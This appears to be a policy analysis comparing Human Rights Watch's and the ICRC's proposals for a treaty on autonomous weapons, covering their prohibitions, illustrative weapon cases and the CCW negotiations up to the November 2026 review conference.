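In *Crunch Time*, HRW wrote that the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had proposed "similar legal frameworks", a similarity Article 36 had noted in May. Both proposals combine prohibitions with regulation, and both prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. HRW had already included that prohibition in its October 2020 proposal, so it did not take the idea from the ICRC's recommendation. The campaign's guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (November 2021), lists these weapons first among those to ban.

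The other prohibition is harder to match. Human Rights Watch described both organisations as wanting to ban inexplicable or unpredictable systems, "i.e., systems that lacked meaningful human control", but the ICRC's recommendation does not equate inexplicable or unpredictable systems with those that lack such control.

People must be able to foresee what will trigger a weapon to meaningfully control it, but that alone is not enough. HRW treated predictability as only one of several components of control. In *Areas of Alignment*, it gave unpredictable machine-learning systems as an example of weapons without meaningful human control, which implies that other kinds of weapons also lack it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had chosen the word "meaningful" to ensure that control was "substantive rather than superficial".

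Suppose a navy places a torpedo in a narrow strait and sets it to attack one class of enemy warship, which it identifies by sound. The software is simple and thoroughly tested. The navy has cleared the strait of other vessels, and the torpedo disables itself after an hour. Its users can understand, predict and explain what it will do, so the ICRC's first prohibition would probably not apply. Yet the torpedo sends back no information and nobody can call it off, even if the warship surrenders.

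One could argue from HRW's criteria either that this weapon lacks meaningful human control by its nature, or that its tight limits on time, place and target make up for the missing off switch. The campaign's proposal does not resolve this, because the campaign had not settled which components a treaty should require.

The ICRC would not necessarily allow the torpedo. Its third recommendation calls for supervision and timely deactivation, though its 2024 draft allows weapons that disable themselves when nobody can switch them off. The two organisations share a broad aim, since the ICRC told the CCW in August 2021 that its rules were meant to retain "sufficient human control and judgement". But HRW also makes human control the legal test for a ban, while the ICRC's tests are whether people can foresee a weapon's effects and whether the weapon targets people.

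| | HRW and the campaign | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| General obligation | Maintain meaningful human control over the use of force | No separate obligation; human control is the purpose of the rules |
| Prohibition based on control or predictability | Weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control | Weapons designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects |
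| Prohibition based on human targets | Autonomous weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons |
| Development and production | Both prohibitions expressly cover them, as well as use | The wording covers design and use but does not expressly mention development or production |
| Law enforcement | Covered, because the treaty would apply in all circumstances | Not expressly addressed; the recommendations focus on armed conflict |
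| Limits on permitted systems | Positive obligations to ensure meaningful human control, which could include limits on time, area and targets | Limits on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, with human supervision and deactivation |
| Non-binding measures | Not an acceptable substitute for a treaty | Welcome alongside binding rules |
| Forum | A CCW protocol if possible; otherwise an independent process or the UN General Assembly | Supports work in the CCW and other effective initiatives, without choosing an alternative forum |

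The last two rows matter because the CCW works by consensus. HRW worried that states would settle for a political declaration or a voluntary code instead of a treaty, and told them not to.

HRW leaned towards an independent process. Governments had adopted the landmine treaty less than a year after Canada launched talks outside the CCW, and finished the cluster munitions treaty in 15 months. The General Assembly would give a treaty more authority, since nearly every state belongs to it, but HRW expected it to be slower. During the nuclear ban negotiations there, campaigners could not enter the working groups that drafted the text.

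### Four weapons under both proposals

Neither organisation issued a ruling on each of the following weapons. The answers are inferences from the wording of the two proposals.

The Phalanx system, a ship's missile defence, automatically detects and fires on incoming missiles. Both proposals would probably allow it, because missiles are military objects by nature and a crew can switch the system on for a short time, away from civilians, and supervise it. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Propose Elements of a New Treaty* describes the campaign's proposed restrictions as narrow and aimed at future weapons. But HRW treats time to deliberate as a component of control, and a missile may leave the crew only seconds. HRW would have to accept that the crew exercises enough control beforehand, when it decides where and when to activate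 the system.

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that can circle for up to nine hours, searching for air-defence radar emissions and diving on any radar it finds. Its trigger is easy to understand and it targets an object, so the ICRC would probably want it regulated rather than banned. But during a long search over a city, the user may not know whether the radar it finds will be next to a block of flats. That could make its effects unpredictable enough to fall under the ICRC's first prohibition. HRW's position would depend more on whether an operator could watch the munition and stop it. If not, HRW would have grounds to call for a ban even where the ICRC would accept limits on time and area.

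Both organisations would prohibit an autonomous sentry gun that detects people and shoots them without further human intervention, however predictable it was. If police used the gun at a border in peacetime, HRW's proposal would clearly apply, but the ICRC's position is less certain because it focuses on armed conflict. If a guard had to approve each shot, the gun would fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. HRW might still object if the guard approved every shot without thinking, because the general obligation it proposes covers the use of force, not only autonomous weapons.

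The ethical argument fits the proposed rules least well when a weapon attacks crewed vehicles. In its May paper, the ICRC contrasted weapons that target people with weapons that target "unmanned military objects such as missiles", so a tank with soldiers inside fit neither category. Maurer had been clearer in his speech, giving tanks as an example of a permissible type of target. In August the ICRC specified that its prohibition covered force against persons "directly as opposed to against objects". HRW's ban on targeting people concerns profiles that represent human beings, such as their weight or heat, so it would not obviously cover a profile of a tank either. Both organisations would therefore probably regulate such a weapon rather than ban it, provided that people could predict and control it.

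Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) had warned that a ban on targeting people would not be enough. An army that wanted to kill fighters travelling in pickup trucks could set its weapons to recognise the trucks. The ICRC's suggested limit to military objectives by nature would rule this out, because a pickup is not inherently military. However, the ICRC offered that limit only as an example of what states might adopt. HRW's proposal allows for restrictions on types of target without specifying which vehicles they would protect.

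## The two organisations and the treaty talks up to November 2026

HRW wanted the CCW's December 2021 review conference to open treaty negotiations, but governments agreed only to keep meeting in 2022. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, said the result fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. It compared the situation to the one that had led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, which governments negotiated outside the CCW.

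HRW came to the same conclusion. Shortly before the conference, it still listed a CCW protocol among the possible routes to a treaty. It had given up on that route by 10 November 2022, when it and the Harvard clinic published *An Agenda for Action*, whose first chapter is headed "Why the CCW Has Run Its Course".

### Whether to leave the CCW

In its news release, Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the consensus rule, under which India and Russia in particular had blocked proposals for negotiations over the previous year. Both countries had also tried to keep non-governmental organisations out of the discussions. HRW wanted governments to start again, either in an independent process or through the UN General Assembly.

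It identified four features that had helped such processes produce strong treaties quickly. The participants shared a common purpose, so they could debate what a treaty should contain instead of whether to have one. They could decide by vote, so no single country could veto a decision. They also set clear, ambitious deadlines and committed to inclusivity.

The first and last of these can conflict. A process for governments that already want a treaty is likely to lose those that don't, which include some of the main developers of the weapons. At a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, also warned against moving them out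 of the CCW.

HRW answered that a treaty would stigmatise the removal of human control and so discourage arms races and proliferation. Another answer is that staying in the CCW would not bind the major powers either, because a CCW protocol applies only to the states that join it. By May 2026 the protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties, compared with 128 for the convention itself. The consensus rule makes major powers more likely to join a protocol, because they have had to accept its text, but it also lets them weaken that text before it is adopted.

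In the 2022 release, HRW said that more than 70 countries, non-governmental organisations and the ICRC regarded a treaty with "prohibitions and restrictions" as necessary, urgent and achievable. This wording was closer to the ICRC's position than the "ban" headline of 2021. But a reader could miss that the ICRC had endorsed a treaty, not HRW's plan to negotiate it outside the CCW.

The release also described meaningful human control in terms closer to the ICRC's. HRW said it was widely understood to require technology that is understandable, predictable and "constrained in space and time". This description leaves out the ability to intervene after activation, which Docherty had listed among the components of control in 2019, so a well-tested torpedo that nobody can recall might satisfy it.

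### The Red Cross stays

The ICRC kept working within the CCW while appealing to governments more widely. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on world leaders to start negotiating a binding treaty and finish by 2026, as Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported. They did not specify a forum, so their call was compatible with both HRW's plan and a CCW protocol, but they did not endorse HRW's plan.

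By 2026 the ICRC had become more specific. Spoljaric and Guterres renewed their appeal on 25 August, saying that the CCW's November conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Two weeks later the ICRC asked for a new CCW protocol. None of these appeals endorsed an alternative forum, although Maurer's promise in 2021 to support "all initiatives" had allowed for one.

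The two organisations also preferred different precedents. HRW modelled its plan on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. In a campaign paper for the conference, ICRC (2026) mentioned both but gave most weight to the CCW's own pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers.

Meanwhile the General Assembly, one of HRW's two alternatives, also discussed autonomous weapons but left the talks with the CCW in Geneva. HRW reported that 96 countries attended an Assembly meeting on the subject in May 2025. Later that year a resolution asked the CCW to complete its draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the coalition that HRW co-founded. The Assembly could instead have opened its own negotiations by majority vote.

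The coalition adjusted to this in August 2026, when Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to support a mandate for a CCW protocol and pointed to a procedural alternative if they could not reach consensus. In September, Panama raised one such option, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol.

### Policing and the ban on targeting people

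HRW's other main contribution in these years was *A Hazard to Human Rights*, published with the Harvard clinic in April 2025. It kept the proposal for a treaty with two prohibitions and a set of positive obligations, but argued for it from human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as war. Under that law, police may use lethal force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. HRW doubted that a machine could judge whether a person posed a threat or whether someone could still talk that person down. It also feared that governments would endanger the right to protest if they used such weapons against crowds.

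The ICRC's 2021 recommendations concentrated on armed conflict. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), dated August, the ICRC gave possible police use as a further reason to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It argued that if armies developed these weapons, police and other security forces might use them too, which would probably violate the rule that force must be a last resort. It added that armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify the weapons.

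The same paper proposed treaty language that would prohibit states "in all circumstances" from developing or using two kinds of lethal autonomous weapon: those triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and those with a target profile that otherwise represents a person. The first description resembles the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second is close to the campaign's 2019 proposal, in which it objected to target profiles that represent people.

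This wording narrowed two of the differences from 2021. The ICRC now expressly included development, and "in all circumstances" could apply beyond the battlefield. But the CCW governs armed conflict, so a protocol to it would probably not cover most policing, even if governments accepted the ICRC's phrase. HRW's interest in another forum therefore concerned what a treaty could cover as well as how quickly states could agree on it.

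In August 2026 the ICRC also called it necessary to restrict targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, which it had offered in 2021 as one example of a possible limit. It listed tanks among the permissible targets. The rule would close the pickup-truck loophole but still allow autonomous attacks on crewed tanks.

That August, an ICRC expert said the organisation did not seek to prohibit all autonomous weapons. The working paper supports this, since a rule about which objects a weapon may attack would have no purpose if all autonomous attacks were illegal.

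### What happened to the draft text

In 2023 the CCW's members asked their group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, and worked from a draft that he revised during the talks. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus", a condition that mattered a good deal in the final week.

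The July 2026 draft report contained a version of the ICRC's first prohibition but not its second. Paragraph 32 barred the use of lethal autonomous weapons when their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A separate paragraph required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted governments to keep both paragraphs.

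Paragraph 32 was narrower than the ICRC's proposal. It covered the use of a weapon but not its design, and it concerned the weapon's effects, not whether people understood what would trigger it. For example, if an army confined a weapon with opaque software to a small area containing only enemy equipment, the commander might be able to anticipate and limit the damage without being able to explain why the weapon struck one vehicle and not another. Paragraph 32 would probably allow this use, but the ICRC's 2024 two-part test would not.

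The July draft did not prohibit targeting people. It also no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, as the versions of May and December 2025 had. The ICRC said these two gaps significantly undermined the text. Even so, it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and asked governments to add the missing rules.

Governments instead removed more from the text before the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At the preparatory meeting the following week, several delegations described what they had given up to reach consensus. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability, and said that the report no longer recognised the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC confirmed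 that neither of its proposed prohibitions was in the final text, and said that the ban on unpredictable weapons had enjoyed broad support throughout the talks.

Some of the substance remained in a weaker form. In den Bosch said that the risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. The text kept more of the ICRC's third recommendation than of the two prohibitions. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, it listed appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. It also called for the ability to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and for measures against operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily.

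The agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon was also close to the ICRC's. It covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but left out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. States had argued over a definition for years, and the United States named this one as one of the group's two main advances, along with the text's account of human judgement and control.

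Of the two missing prohibitions, the one on autonomous weapons that target people matters more in law. The ICRC regarded paragraph 32 as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so deleting it did not make such attacks legal. Panama insisted that nobody could read the new text as weakening existing law. But existing law has no general rule against autonomous weapons that target people, so if a treaty leaves that prohibition out, an army that believes its weapon can tell soldiers from civilians may go on developing it.

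The deletion makes it harder to argue that existing law is enough. If governments accept that the law already forbids weapons with uncontrollable effects, they should be able to write that down. Russia nevertheless told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It saw large humanitarian advantages in the weapons and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

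In response, the ICRC treated the quality of the text and the decision to negotiate as separate questions. Its delegate told the meeting that the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The ICRC argued that governments should settle both prohibitions during negotiations and not use them as a reason for delay. This was a reasonable way to keep the talks moving, but it meant starting from a text without either prohibition, in a forum where any state that opposed them could block their return.

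### The conference of November 2026

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Under the voting rules HRW favoured, five objections would not have blocked negotiations.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States proposed an alternative: a non-binding document that governments could revise as technology and military practice changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

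Flexibility is an advantage where rules describe particular technologies. It is a weaker argument against the ICRC's prohibitions, which would not need rewriting for each new kind of sensor because they concern what users can foresee and whom a weapon targets. Governments could also combine the two approaches. Switzerland was open to a mix of binding and political commitments, and the ICRC had welcomed non-binding measures in 2021 as long as they accompanied a treaty.

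Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a much faster schedule on 13 November. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's meetings. 日本時事新聞 compared these proposals, and a third in the conference papers, with the mandate that governments adopted:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
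|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW members | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

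The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Two days later the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, adopting the phrase on which HRW had based its proposal. But the ICRC still asked for bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, rather than a general ban on weapons without meaningful human control.

At the midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This is a better measure of support for a treaty than the October vote, because the instrument that resolution called for did not have to be binding. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) cites a Swiss news report that the United States was among those that opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The members could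 not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference. They finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after the official closing date of the 20th.

The mandate they adopted requires the experts to produce an instrument "without prejudging its nature", though the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The experts must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs further development. They must then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

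Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward. There is some basis for that, since the previous mandate was only for the elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, but the second is more accurate because governments had settled little about whether the rules would be law, which was the question HRW and the ICRC cared about most.

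After the conference, the ICRC also regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). It called the outcome a missed opportunity but took the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal. It again asked for a treaty along the lines of its 2021 recommendations. The 2026 deadline that Spoljaric and Guterres had set for finishing such a treaty would now pass without negotiations having begun.

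The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. They must adopt their 2028 report by consensus, so they can recommend a binding protocol only if both Russia and the United States agree.
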